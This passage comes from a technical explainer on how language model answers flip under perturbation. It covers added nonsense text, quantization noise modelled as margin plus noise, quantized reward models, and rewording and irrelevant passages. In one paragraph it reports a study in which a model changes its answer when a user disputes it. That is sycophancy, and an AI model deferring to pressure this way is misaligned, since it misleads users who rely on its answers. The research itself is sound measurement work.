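The accuracy of gpt-5.5 never changed by more than 0.9 points, but on GPQA-Diamond its chance of answering correctly fell by an average of 12.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Mistral-Large-3 lost 3.0 points overall on the same benchmark and 53.2 on its worst-affected tenth. The low figures for Humanity's Last Exam are weak evidence of robustness, because a model that is right 5% of the time has few correct answers to lose.

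The added text barely changed the results on most questions. Across the eight models, the 10% of questions that improved most and the 10% that worsened most accounted for 88.3% of the total change. In one case, gpt-5.4 correctly answered 20 for 22 ÷ 2 + 9 without the added text, but 19 with it. Gains and losses did not always cancel out. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite had the highest instability, 13.6% on GPQA-Diamond, but most of it was improvement, and its accuracy rose by 8.5 points.

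Even ten tokens of invented words caused some instability. Longer texts generally caused more, but they also affected different questions. For gpt-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens and by 10,000 tokens had a correlation of only 0.08. Asking gpt-4.1 to reason step by step on MMLU-Pro cut its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. Training that raised accuracy sometimes made a model less steady. Instruction tuning raised gemma-4-12B's accuracy on MMLU from 58.5% to 78.5%, but it also raised the model's worst-tail degradation from 24.5 to 40.7.

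### Correcting for sampling noise

In the running example, two answers sampled at temperature 1 differ about 45% of the time even without any perturbation, so counting such differences as flips would make any perturbation seem to have a large effect.

Drawing 20 answers per condition reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time and the added text has no effect. Two groups of 20 answers will differ in their share of correct answers by about 12.5 percentage points on average. Positive and negative differences cancel in the accuracy change, but not in instability, which uses their absolute values. Chance distorts worst-tail degradation even more, because selecting the questions with the largest measured losses also selects those where chance exaggerated the loss most.

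Zhang and colleagues estimate how large these effects would be if the added text had no effect on the answers. For each question, they sample with replacement from the 20 answers given without added text to create a simulated baseline group and ten more simulated groups, one for each text. Any difference between these groups is sampling noise. They calculate instability and worst-tail degradation from the simulated data, repeat the procedure 1,000 times, and subtract the averages from the measured values.

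| Worst-tail degradation on GPQA-Diamond | Measured | Expected from noise | After subtraction | Split-sample estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 28.9 | 16.8 | 12.2 | 15.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 65.3 | 12.1 | 53.2 | 61.7 |

(The subtracted figures come from unrounded values.) More than half of gpt-5.5's measured loss was noise, while most of Mistral-Large-3's remained.

The last column uses a different correction. The researchers split the answers in half, used one half to find the worst 10% of questions, and measured the loss on those questions with the other half. Chance errors in the first half therefore don't carry over into the measurement. The ranking is still noisy, so it misses some of the worst-affected questions and the estimate tends to be too low. Even so, it exceeds the subtracted figure in 31 of 32 model-benchmark combinations. Subtraction probably removes too much, since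 noise adds little to the absolute size of a large, real loss. The published worst-tail figures are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, although they are imprecise. On GPQA-Diamond, the worst tenth is only 19 questions, and the 95% interval for Mistral-Large-3's split-sample estimate runs from 40.0 to 74.8.

### Predicting which answers change

Zhang and colleagues found almost no sign that some questions are fragile for every model. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one model had an average correlation of 0.00 with those in another. Two models typically shared about 8 of their 50 most-degraded questions, where chance alone would give 5. If models did share fragile questions, one could find them once and remove or flag them.

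Sampling noise can't account for such a low correlation. When the researchers split a model's answers in half, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, so each model's pattern was fairly repeatable. They calculate that a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have measured at least 0.22. Ambiguous wording did not explain the changes either. Three models flagged questions that were ambiguous or left out necessary information, and the number of flags was unrelated to the size or direction of the change in gpt-5.4's accuracy.

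The model's own uncertainty was a better guide to how much its accuracy would change. The study measured uncertainty as s(1 − s), where s is the share of correct answers without added text. This is highest when the model is right half the time and zero when it is always right or always wrong. Its rank correlation with the squared change in accuracy was 0.66, but this was inflated because the same answers were used to calculate both. With separate answers for each, the correlation fell to 0.21. Uncertainty had almost no relation to the direction of the change, so it helps identify questions on which accuracy may change but doesn't predict whether the model will do better or worse on them.

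The corrected figure understates the relation because both quantities are estimated from few answers. By the study's rough calculation, even a perfect relation would have produced a measured correlation of only 0.43, so the true correlation may be near 0.5. The measure is also a poor stand-in for the logit margin on questions the model gets wrong. A model that switches between two wrong answers has a small margin, but s is zero and so is its measured uncertainty.

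### What each measure requires and returns

| | Logit margin | Flip rate | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per question | One | At least two, often many | At least two, often many |
| Access to the model | Logits or log-probabilities | Answers | Answers |
| Answer key | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Result | The lead on each question | Share of answers changed by a chosen family of perturbations | Net change in correct answers |
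| What it leaves out | Size and direction of the disturbance | Whether changes are improvements | Flips that cancel or stay wrong |

The margin takes by far the least computation of the three. The main experiment in *The Illusion of Robustness* needed 40 answers per question, or 20,000 for a benchmark of 500 questions, while one run gives the margin of every question without a choice of perturbation. The margin helps identify answers that might flip. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* sorted each model's correct answers by their lead in probability on the unedited question. The quarter with the smallest leads contained between 63% and 97% of the answers that later became wrong, depending on the model and the number of edits. Most answers in that quarter still stayed correct. By the study's figures, the heavier edits made about 11% of them wrong for Qwen3-32B and 22% for Gemma-3-4B.

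Reordering the options gives a similar result. Ok and colleagues used the probability gap between the top two options in one ordering to separate questions whose answers flipped from those whose answers did not, with a median AUROC of 0.85. The gap was less useful for separating flips from answers that stayed wrong in every order (AUROC 0.70), because small gaps are common among those answers too.

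Larger disturbances can affect even answers with wide leads. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations in which a user disputes the model's answer, and compared each with a copy without the objection. The objection had several times more effect when the model was close to a tie. But in the most affected cases, about half of the total effect came from items on which the model was certain, so checking only items with small margins would have missed much of the effect.

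The flip rate directly measures how often a perturbation changes a model's answer, but a lower rate is not always an improvement. Ok and colleagues tested a method that presents the options in two opposite orders, multiplies each option's two probabilities and picks the option with the highest product. The method substantially reduced the flip rate and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. However, the share of questions for which the model gave the same wrong answer under every ordering rose by 6.2 points, so much of the added stability came from consistently wrong answers.

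The flip rate also depends on which perturbations are used. Huang and Zhang tested eleven models with objections that asserted the opposite answer and with objections that only challenged the model's answer. The models' rankings under the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated.

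## Flips caused by rounding and compression

Compressing a model disturbs it less than arguing with it does. The question stays the same and rounding changes each weight only slightly, so the logit margin is more likely to predict how many answers will flip.

Developers have mostly judged a compressed model by whether it keeps the original's accuracy. Dutta and colleagues argued that this test misses much of what changes. In their main comparison of six quantization schemes on seven tasks, accuracy stayed within about 2 percentage points of the 16-bit original's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between correct and wrong.

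Gains and losses were roughly equal because wrong answers have smaller margins and change more often. This offsets the fact that a correct answer that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong answer to a four-option question would become correct only one time in three if it changed at random. On MMLU, the top option of Llama-2-70B led by an average of 76 percentage points when it was correct and 43 when it was wrong. A 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. At these rates, a model that starts with 60% accuracy would lose 3.0% of all questions and change its wrong answer on another 5.3%. If half of those changes landed on the correct option, it would gain 2.6%, and its accuracy would fall by only about 0.4 percentage points.

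### The margin plus noise

Dutta and colleagues also compared the log-probabilities of individual tokens before and after quantization, and the differences looked like symmetric noise. That suggests a simple model. Let m be the margin before compression and e the amount by which compression changes it:

m′ = m + e

The competitor has overtaken the original answer if m′ is negative. Suppose e has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, whatever the original margin. The answer then flips with probability

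P(flip) = Φ(−m/s)

| m/s | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% |

With the running example's margin of 0.8 nats, the chance of a flip is 2.3% when s is 0.4 and 16% when s is 0.8. The formula has the same form as the one for a flat boundary, with the margin as the distance. Here s is the standard deviation of the change in the difference between two logits, so independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 on each logit gives an s of 0.42.

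Rounding the same weights twice gives the same result, so whether a particular answer flips is not random. The probability is the share of answers expected to flip across many questions with the same margin. At a margin of 2s, about 2.3% should flip.

*QuantiBias* (2026), a study of how compression affects social bias in language models, describes the noise e, to a first approximation, as the sum of every weight's rounding error multiplied by that weight's influence on the margin. This sum is about as likely to be positive as negative. Removing one bit doubles the spacing between the values a weight can take, so s should double too.

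Measurements come close to this. Khan and Tiwari rounded Laya's weights in groups of 32 and measured how widely the new margins scattered around a line fitted to the old ones. The last column of the table below applies the formula to an answer with a margin of 3 nats.

| Bits per weight | Scatter (s) | Predicted chance of a flip at 3 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.43 | Below one in a billion |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.003% |
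| 4 | 1.30 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 2.47 | 11% |

The scatter grows by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 with each bit removed. Because the normal curve falls steeply, an answer with a wide margin can seem unaffected by compression for several steps and then start to flip. *QuantiBias* uses this to explain why its models kept refusing overtly harmful requests at low precision while bias in their open-ended replies got worse. In this explanation, safety training gives refusals wide margins but leaves many open-ended choices close to a tie.

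*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tested the curve on LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. The researchers stored weights and intermediate values in 4 bits and checked about 100,000 token choices per model. With s fitted to the data, the curve differed from the observed flip rate by an average of 0.1 percentage points on LLaDA and 0.8 on Dream. Among choices with margins below 0.1, 47% flipped on LLaDA and 51% on Dream, close to the 50% the formula gives for a tie.

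The noise model also implies that a flip will usually select the runner-up. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found this in quantized models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Compression mostly made these agents repeat wrong tool names that the original models had occasionally produced, and only 0.18% of the failures were new.

### From margins to a flip rate

To predict the flip rate for a set of items, we need to know how many are near a tie. Let ρ(0) be the density of margins at zero, measured as a share of items per nat. A density of 0.05 per nat means that about 0.5% of items have a margin below 0.1 nats.

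Suppose compression moves every margin toward zero by d. The items that flip are those with margins below d, and if the density is roughly constant over that short range, their share is ρ(0) × d. With symmetric noise, only half of the shifts go toward zero, and the other half widen the margin. Averaging over shifts of all sizes gives

flip rate ≈ ½ × ρ(0) × mean |e|

With a density of 0.05 per nat and a mean absolute shift of 0.4 nats, the flip rate is ½ × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.01, or 1%. Doubling either the number of near-ties or the size of the shifts doubles the flip rate.

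This version requires shifts that are symmetric, unrelated to the margin and small compared with the spread of margins, but they don't have to be normally distributed. If they are, and the density of margins is constant, 79% of flips should come from items with m/s below 1, and 98% from items with m/s below 2.

Felicio derived the density formula and tested it on altered copies of language models. The full study covers 802 copies of 19 models, altered in nine ways, including quantization, pruning (setting weights to zero), layer removal and random noise on the weights. Felicio ran each copy on text generated by the original model, or in some cases on natural text, and compared the two models' top tokens at every position.

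The measurements supported both parts of the formula. Across the 372 copies used for this check, a median of 50.4% of shifts at positions with small margins narrowed the margin. The observed flip rate was 0.93 to 1.09 times the predicted rate, depending on the kind of text. The density has to exclude exact ties between the top two tokens, which occurred at a median of 1.2% of positions because BF16 logits can differ only in steps of 0.0625 to 0.25 nats. Felicio recomputed the logits in 32-bit precision for the margin tests.

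### Total variation and token flips

Measuring the density of margins requires the original model's logits. Felicio found a summary statistic that gives nearly the same information. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions:

TV = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

The total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. In the running example, raising B's logit by 1.0 moves 24 percentage points to B, so the total variation is 0.24.

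Across the 802 copies, the flip rate was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. The ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of copies. A copy with an average total variation of 2% therefore changes about 2% of top tokens.

No theorem requires the ratio of flip rate to average total variation to be near one. Felicio proves only an upper limit on the flip rate, and the copies reached a median of 16% of that limit. But a case with two tokens shows why a ratio near one is plausible. A small shift e in the margin moves |e| × p(a) × p(b) of probability between the tokens. The product p(a) × p(b) is 0.25 at a tie, shrinks as the margin widens, and integrates to exactly ½ over all margins from zero upward. If margins are evenly spread, average total variation is therefore ½ × ρ(0) × mean |e|, the same as the flip rate. In real text, two effects largely cancel: wide margins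 are rarer than near-ties, which raises the ratio, and probability also moves among lower-ranked tokens, which reduces it.

Developers more often report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Dutta and colleagues found to rise with the flip rate. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the shift, so four times the divergence means only about twice as many flips. The conversion from divergence to flips also varies fourfold between models and texts. When Felicio compared pairs of copies from different models and texts, the copy with the smaller divergence had more flips in 10.8% of cases, compared with 1.3% for the copy with the smaller total variation.

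The relation between flips and total variation has limits. Felicio recorded predictions before testing three models outside the original set. The ratio between the two quantities stayed in its earlier range for 37 of 38 copies made with working compression software or released by the developer. On computer code, however, the median ratio fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo-12B and narrowly missed the predicted range for Granite-3.3-8B.

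Khan and Tiwari found a much larger failure when they deleted Laya's last eight layers. The average total variation was 61%, but only 2.4% of decisions flipped. Deletion flattened the probabilities without changing their order much, as dividing all the logits by a constant would. Across their layer deletions, the median ratio of flips to total variation was 0.07 on items like those in Laya's training. For rounding, the median ratio was 0.92 on those items but 1.83 on public benchmark questions, where 59% of margins were below 1 nat.

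Felicio measured token flips, not answer flips. Each copy read a fixed text, so the figures leave out how one changed token alters the text that follows. They also count a harmless change of wording the same as a wrong number. Two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B had nearly the same token flip rate on school mathematics problems, but one lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

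### Quantized reward models

Reward models provide a test on complete decisions. A reward model gives each reply to a prompt a single score, and developers use these scores to choose the better of two replies. The margin is the difference between the two scores, and no third reply can affect the choice.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, quantized eight reward models with four 4-bit methods. On 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of such models, between 1.1% and 12.3% of decisions flipped. Three of the results show how little the accuracy change may reveal:

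| Reward model and 4-bit method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, NF4 | 88.41% | 88.38% | 60 | 59 | 3.99% |
| Qwen3-8B, NF4 | 95.08% | 94.87% | 21 | 15 | 1.21% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain rounding | 87.54% | 82.58% | 258 | 110 | 12.33% |

The Llama model changed 119 decisions, with a net loss of one correct decision. It started with about 2,640 correct decisions and 346 wrong ones, and 2.3% of the correct decisions flipped, compared with 17% of the wrong ones. Dutta and colleagues described the same imbalance, and here it was just large enough to offset the much greater number of correct decisions. For the smallest Qwen model, the imbalance was too small to do this, and accuracy fell by 5 points.

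The score scales of different reward models are not comparable, so Shewale and colleagues divided each margin m by s, the standard deviation of the changes that quantization made to that model's margins. They measured s from the scores rather than fitting it to the flips. After this rescaling, the flip curves of six models under NF4 all lay close to Φ(−m/s). Across 30 combinations of model and method, 88.9% to 100% of flips had an m/s below 2, in line with the 98% expected for normal noise and evenly spread margins.

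The predicted totals were less accurate. The formula overestimated the flip rate in all 30 combinations, typically by 20% to 45%. Shewale and colleagues do not explain why. A few very large margin shifts may be responsible, since they raise the standard deviation more than the mean absolute shift, and the flip rate depends on the mean absolute shift.

The formula instead predicted too few flips for some chat models acting as judges, which compare two replies and name the better one. For Qwen2.5-3B with plain rounding, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. Many of these decisions flipped at an m/s of 3 to 5, where normally distributed noise should almost never cause a flip.

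Any formula in which the chance of a flip falls as the margin grows ranks a model's items by fragility in the same order. In the study's tests on held-out data, that ranking had an AUROC of 0.927. For estimating how many decisions will flip, counting flips on a sample of similar items worked better than using the formula.

Larger reward models flipped less often because their margins were wider relative to the noise. Within the Qwen3 family under NF4, the share of decisions with m/s below 2 fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0% at 8 billion.

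The consequences depend on what the scores are used for. When six quantized reward models each picked the best of 64 solutions to a mathematics problem, they chose a different solution from the original on 14.6% to 65.7% of problems. These rates are high partly because, with so many candidates, another solution often scores nearly as well as the best one. But the new choice usually reached the same result, so the final answer changed on only 2.6% to 9.6% of problems.

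### Shrinking margins or a constant offset

Symmetric noise leaves the average margin unchanged, and there is evidence that compression reduces it. According to Khan and Tiwari, a 2026 paper by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama proposes that quantization shrinks margins roughly linearly:

m′ ≈ c × m + b

with c usually below 1. They report that this fit predicts flip rates for 16 language models.

Shrinkage alone flips nothing, because a positive margin multiplied by a positive number stays positive. It makes flips more likely because the same noise now acts on a smaller margin, so their probability becomes Φ(−cm/s). A constant offset b gives Φ(−(m + b)/s) instead. The table compares the two, using a noise level of 1.30 nats:

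| Original margin | Noise only | Margins shrink by 20% | Margins fall by 0.43 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 27% | 33% |
| 2 nats | 6.2% | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| 4 nats | 0.10% | 0.69% | 0.30% |

An offset causes most of its flips near a tie, where it can push the flip rate above one half. Shrinkage matters more for answers with wide margins.

Khan and Tiwari fitted the line to Laya's margins before and after rounding. The slope stayed between 0.95 and 1.01 at every precision, so there was almost no shrinkage. The offset was close to zero at 8 and 6 bits, −0.43 nats at 4 bits and −1.23 at 3 bits, while the noise grew as described above. A line fitted to half of the items predicted the flip rate on the other half to within 1.3 percentage points. This shows that rounding doesn't always cause shrinkage, but the result comes from one small model and synthetic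 questions, so it doesn't refute a claim about 16 much larger models.

A negative offset seems to conflict with Felicio's almost even split between shifts in the two directions. The difference may come from how the margin is defined. Felicio follows the same two tokens before and after compression, while Khan and Tiwari compare the original answer with whichever other option is strongest afterward. If noise moves several competitors, the strongest afterward will tend to be one that moved up. For two tied competitors with independent noise of standard deviation 1, the higher one ends up 0.56 above their starting point on average. Symmetric noise can therefore produce a negative offset that grows with the noise. Khan and Tiwari do not test how much of their offset comes from this effect.

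Other evidence for smaller margins is inconclusive. *HiFA4* (2026), which presents a method for 4-bit attention calculations, compares margins on questions that the original model and two 4-bit versions all answer correctly. Direct conversion to 4 bits moved the margins toward zero on two benchmarks, but either shrinkage or an offset could cause this. Shewale and colleagues also found that some quantization methods shrink margins, but accounting for this did not improve their predictions of flips on held-out data.

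Layer deletion is the clearest case of shrinkage, and it caused few flips. With eight of Laya's layers deleted, the fitted slope was 0.11, so margins had shrunk to about a ninth of their original size. The fitted line predicted that 11.6% of decisions would flip, nearly five times the 2.4% that did. This prediction assumes the remaining noise is equally large at every margin, which may be wrong when compression rescales the scores.

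Whatever happens to the average margin, small original margins still identify the items most at risk. Across all of Khan and Tiwari's compression methods, the original margin separated flipped from unflipped items with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.99:

| Change to Laya | Flip rate | AUROC of the original margin |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit rounding | 0.5% | 0.99 |
| 4-bit rounding | 5.4% | 0.91 |
| 3-bit rounding | 15.3% | 0.78 |
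| Last eight layers deleted | 2.4% | 0.91 |
| A quarter of attention heads removed | 27.4% | 0.72 |

The range was 0.78 to 0.99 for rounding alone. The margin becomes less informative under heavier compression because the noise is large enough to flip answers that started with a wide lead.

### Confident flips and flips without compression

Compressing a model to 4 bits can flip an answer even when the original model gave it a high probability. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) tested two 8-bit and two 4-bit versions of Clef-flash, a model that chooses among given options. The original model's top probability was below 70% on 16.3% of questions, and these contained 98% to 100% of the 8-bit flips and 86% to 90% of the 4-bit flips. One 4-bit version also changed the answer on 11 of the 18,125 questions where the original model gave its answer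 a probability of at least 90%, which means a margin of at least 2.2 nats. The most confident answer to flip had an original probability of 96.9%, a margin of at least 3.4 nats.

Some flips in such comparisons come from how the model is run rather than from the number of bits. Khan and Tiwari cite the same study's finding that changing the software engine, restarting, and batching differently changed up to 0.92% of decisions. When they reran Laya on one graphics card with different batch sizes and item orders, none of 2,294 decisions changed. This background rate therefore depends on the system, and a comparison that changes both the precision and the software will overstate how many flips compression causes.

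*Chinese Decision* (2026) measured the background rate of flips in three small decision models on 307,900 decisions. Converting the models from 16 to 8 bits changed 0.81% to 1.08% of their top choices but shifted accuracy by at most 0.018 percentage points. Merging the weights added in fine-tuning into the 16-bit model, a routine step before release, changed 0.45% to 0.68% of top choices. In a separate check of the largest model on 1,200 decisions, switching software at 16 bits changed 0.83% of choices, exactly as many as going from 16 to 8 bits within the same software.

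## Flips caused by rewording and irrelevant text

Rounding errors in a model's weights are about as likely to widen a margin as to narrow it, so symmetric noise describes their effect fairly well. Changes to the text are harder to predict because they can push the model toward a particular answer. Even an unrelated passage can make a model more likely to answer "no" to every question. To predict a flip, we need to know which answer the new text makes more likely and how large the original margin was.

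Rewording can flip many answers even when the meaning stays the same. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed the names or number formats in 677 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For example, they replaced "$5" with "5 dollars". Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters went from a correct answer to a wrong one on 28.8% to 45.1% of the problems. Mistral-7B did so on 27.3% of problems when the names changed and 63.1% when the number formats changed. Some of the flips may come from how the researchers extracted the final number from each written solution. The study didn't measure margins, so it doesn't show whether the answers that flipped had been close to a tie.

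### A push towards one answer

For a question with two answers, "yes" and "no", we can give the lead a sign:

m = ln p(yes) − ln p(no)

The signed margin m is positive when the model favours "yes" and negative when it favours "no". The logit margin is the absolute value of m, so it treats a "yes" at 0.1 and a "no" at −0.1 as equally fragile. This is right if disturbances raise and lower m equally often. But if a disturbance lowers m by 1 nat on every question, every "yes" with a margin below 1 nat flips and none of the "no" answers do. The "no" at −0.1 moves to −1.1 and becomes firmer. A list of the smallest margins would then mix the answers that flip with "no" answers that this disturbance can't flip.

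The flip distance has the same limitation, because a particular disturbance may take a longer route to the boundary or move away from it.

Wani and colleagues shifted the images shown to the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B, which turned 694 correct answers wrong and 618 wrong answers correct. They also wrote "Answer is X" on the image, where X was an option the model had not chosen, and this changed 19.2% of answers. Random letters in the same place changed 6.4%, and an empty box changed 4.3%. Compared with random letters, about two-thirds of the flips under the written answers depended on the meaning of the text. When the model's original answer was correct, writing a wrong option on the image changed it 10.7% of the time.

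### Irrelevant text moves the boundary

Text can favour one answer without naming it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked four models yes-or-no questions about images, with and without an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. They then fitted a straight line to the leads:

m(with passage) ≈ a × m(without passage) + b

The slope a is the share of the original lead that remains, and b is a constant shift. Khan and Tiwari fitted a similar line to margins before and after rounding, but they measured the margin of whichever answer the model had selected. Here a positive lead always means "yes", so a negative b shifts the lead towards "no".

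For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a test of whether a named object appears in a picture, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. The model is now tied between "yes" and "no" when 0.55 × m − 1.05 = 0, so m = 1.05 / 0.55, or about 1.9 nats. A "yes" answer stays "yes" only if its original lead was larger than that.

| Original lead | Original answer | Lead with the passage | Answer according to the line | Chance of a flip |
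|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3.0 | Yes | +0.60 | Yes | 14% |
| +1.5 | Yes | −0.23 | No | 66% |
| +0.1 | Yes | −1.00 | No | 97% |
| −0.1 | No | −1.11 | No | 2% |
| −3.0 | No | −2.70 | No | Below 0.001% |

The last column allows for scatter around the line. For illustration, it assumes that the scatter is normally distributed and that the original leads have a standard deviation of 3 nats. Combined with the reported quality of the fit, this gives a scatter of 0.55 nats. The "yes" at 1.5 is about thirty times as likely to flip as the "no" at −0.1, even though its logit margin is fifteen times as large.

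In most of the tests, the flips went mainly from "yes" to "no". If every answer is "yes" or "no", each flip changes the number of "yes" answers by one, so comparing the flip rate with the change in the share of "yes" answers shows how many flips went in each direction. When the researchers introduced the passage as possibly related to the image, Qwen2-VL-7B flipped 42.0% of its answers on MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning, and its share of "yes" answers fell by 41.7 percentage points. On POPE, both figures were 11.6. Nearly all of these flips therefore went from "yes" to "no".

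LLaVA's answers on GQA, a test of reasoning about objects and their positions, moved the other way, toward "yes". With the same introduction, 14.3% of answers flipped and the share of "yes" answers rose by 9.1 points, so about 11.7% went from "no" to "yes" and 2.6% from "yes" to "no". The share also rose slightly when the passage had no introduction, although the line fitted to that condition has a b of −0.92. The two results may disagree because the shares come from written answers and the line from log-probabilities.

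Overall accuracy can hide this kind of effect because answers that become correct offset answers that become wrong, as many did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random letters.

### How well the line fits

R² is the share of the variation in the new leads that the line accounts for. For the two models that Wang and colleagues report in most detail, LLaVA and Qwen2-VL-2B, it ranged from 0.74 to 0.90 across four benchmarks. They also tried other kinds of task:

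| Task | R² |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.73 to 0.94 |
| Realistic questions with irrelevant text | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| Questions with retrieved documents | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Conversations with a mismatched history | 0.75 to 0.85 |

Even with an R² of 0.90, the scatter around the line is about a third as wide as the spread of the new leads, and at 0.58 it is about two-thirds as wide. R² can also be high because the line fits answers with wide leads, which were unlikely to flip anyway. In the paper, LLaVA's flip rate on POPE ranges from 2.3% in the main comparison to 16.6% in a later test, so the tie point of 1.9 nats isn't enough to predict it.

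In that later test, the researchers tried to undo the shift. They fitted a and b on one part of POPE, then subtracted b from each new lead in the other part and divided the result by a. Flips fell from 16.6% to 6.1%, and accuracy rose from 78.0% to 84.6%, compared with 86.1% without the passage. The values fitted on POPE also worked on other benchmarks, cutting LLaVA's flips on GQA from 36.2% to 13.1%.

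Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign, so the correction is equivalent to answering "yes" whenever the new lead is above b instead of above zero. Removing a constant shift was therefore enough to eliminate roughly half to two-thirds of the flips. The slope is useful for working out from the original lead which answers are at risk.

### An explanation from attention

Wang and colleagues suggest that the straight line comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different tokens. Attention gives each token a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so an added passage takes weight away from the image and the question. If the original tokens keep a share λ of the weight, the combined output is an average:

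output ≈ λ × (output from the original tokens) + (1 − λ) × (output from the passage)

If the rest of the network turns this output into a lead in a roughly linear way, the leads combine in the same proportions:

m(with passage) ≈ λ × m(without passage) + (1 − λ) × m(passage)

This is the fitted line, with a = λ and b = (1 − λ) × m(passage). For LLaVA on POPE, the passage would have 45% of the weight and by itself favour "no" by 1.05 / 0.45, or 2.3 nats. Every lead moves towards that value, so a "no" with a lead below 2.3 nats becomes firmer, and one with a larger lead becomes weaker but doesn't flip.

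The paper also found that introducing the passage as possibly related to the image lowered a but left b about the same, which is hard to reconcile with this account. According to the formula, if a falls from 0.55 to 0.40, b should go from −1.05 to −1.40, unless the passage's own bias toward "no" weakens by just enough to offset the change in a. The account also assumes that the passage leaves the attention scores of the original tokens unchanged, and it treats many layers as one. Wang and colleagues do not regard it as a complete causal explanation.

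The slope was highest when the added text supported the correct answer, lower when it was irrelevant, and lowest when it contradicted the correct answer. It stayed below 1 even for supporting text. This ordering did not fully hold in more realistic tasks.

### Predicting which rewrites fail

The sign of the lead is less useful for exam questions with four options, where a rewrite can favour any of them. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* tested how well the margin alone predicts flips on such questions. It used 500 MMLU questions, each with six kinds of rewrite from an existing collection. Two kinds rearrange a sentence into forms such as "It was the enzyme that…" or "What the enzyme did was…", and another adds a red herring.

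The analysis included only questions that the model answered correctly in their original form, so the gold margin and the logit margin are the same. Qwen3-32B answered 399 original questions correctly and failed on 193 of their 2,394 rewrites (8.1%). Gemma 4 31B answered 428 correctly and failed on 185 of 2,568 rewrites (7.2%). The table gives the AUROC of three predictors of these failures.

| Predictor | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
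|---|---|---|
| Margin on the original question | 0.869 | 0.787 |
| Linear estimate from a middle layer | 0.683 | Not reported |
| Margin, displacement and gain | 0.953 | 0.910 |

The linear estimate is a version of the gap-over-gradient formula for flip distance. Halfway through Qwen's layers, the researchers measured δ, the change that the rewrite had made to the last token's internal state. For the gap g between the correct answer and each competitor, they calculated

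R = −(∇g · δ) / g

For each competitor, R is the share of the gap that the change should use up if the slope stays constant. The method takes the largest R and predicts a flip if it is above 1. This did much worse than the margin alone, and R almost never exceeded 1, even for rewrites that failed. The result is surprising because R uses the actual direction of the change, which might be expected to make it more accurate than a distance that assumes the worst direction.

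A later experiment in the same paper helps explain this. Rewriting questions from ReClor, a test of logical reading, changed the correct answer's lead over its closest original competitor by 1.15 nats on average, ignoring sign. The researchers then copied the last token's state at layer 54 of 64 from the rewrite into the run on the original question. This changed the lead by 0.90 nats on average, and the gradient predicted the change with an average error of 0.18. The effects of the transplant and the full rewrite differed by more, 0.39 nats. A rewrite also changes the states of other tokens, which later layers can still use, and the linear estimate ignores those changes. Both errors are probably larger at a middle layer, because more of the computation is still to come.

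The third predictor combines the margin with two other measurements, displacement and gain. Displacement is the length of δ at one late layer, and gain is the factor by which that length grows over the next few layers. The starting and ending layers were 52 and 54 for Qwen, and 38 and 45 for Gemma, which has 60 layers. The researchers fitted the predictor on some questions and kinds of rewrite, then tested it on others. They had chosen the layers by looking at the same collection of questions, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

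The comparison also puts the margin at a disadvantage, because the margin is available before anyone rewrites the question, whereas displacement and gain require running the rewritten question through 54 of Qwen's 64 layers. Getting the new answer then takes little more computation. Displacement and gain help explain flips, but the relevant figures for predicting flips in advance are 0.869 and 0.787.

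On the ReClor rewrites, the combined predictor fitted on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.926 for Qwen, lower than the 0.956 of the margin alone. It also overestimated the risk of failure, predicting 10.0% on average when only 15 of 604 rewrites (2.5%) failed. With so few failures, the difference in AUROC is uncertain, but the extra measurements don't always help.

The original margin is the same for every rewrite of a given question, so it can't be used to pick out the harmful ones. In Qwen, 92 questions had both successful and failed rewrites. In pairs of one failed and one successful rewrite of the same question, the failed one had the larger gain 78% of the time and the larger displacement 68% of the time.

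Some of the failures may be reasonable answers to a changed question. In a check of 100 questions, an AI screen classified all rewrites of three of the six kinds as altering the task and rejected them. Without the rejected rewrites, the combined predictor's AUROC in Qwen fell only from 0.957 to 0.953, but only 19 failures remained.

### Why the direction of an internal change matters

Displacement and gain measure only the size of a change. Its effect on the answer also depends on how directly it points towards a competing answer, as with movements of the final hidden state.

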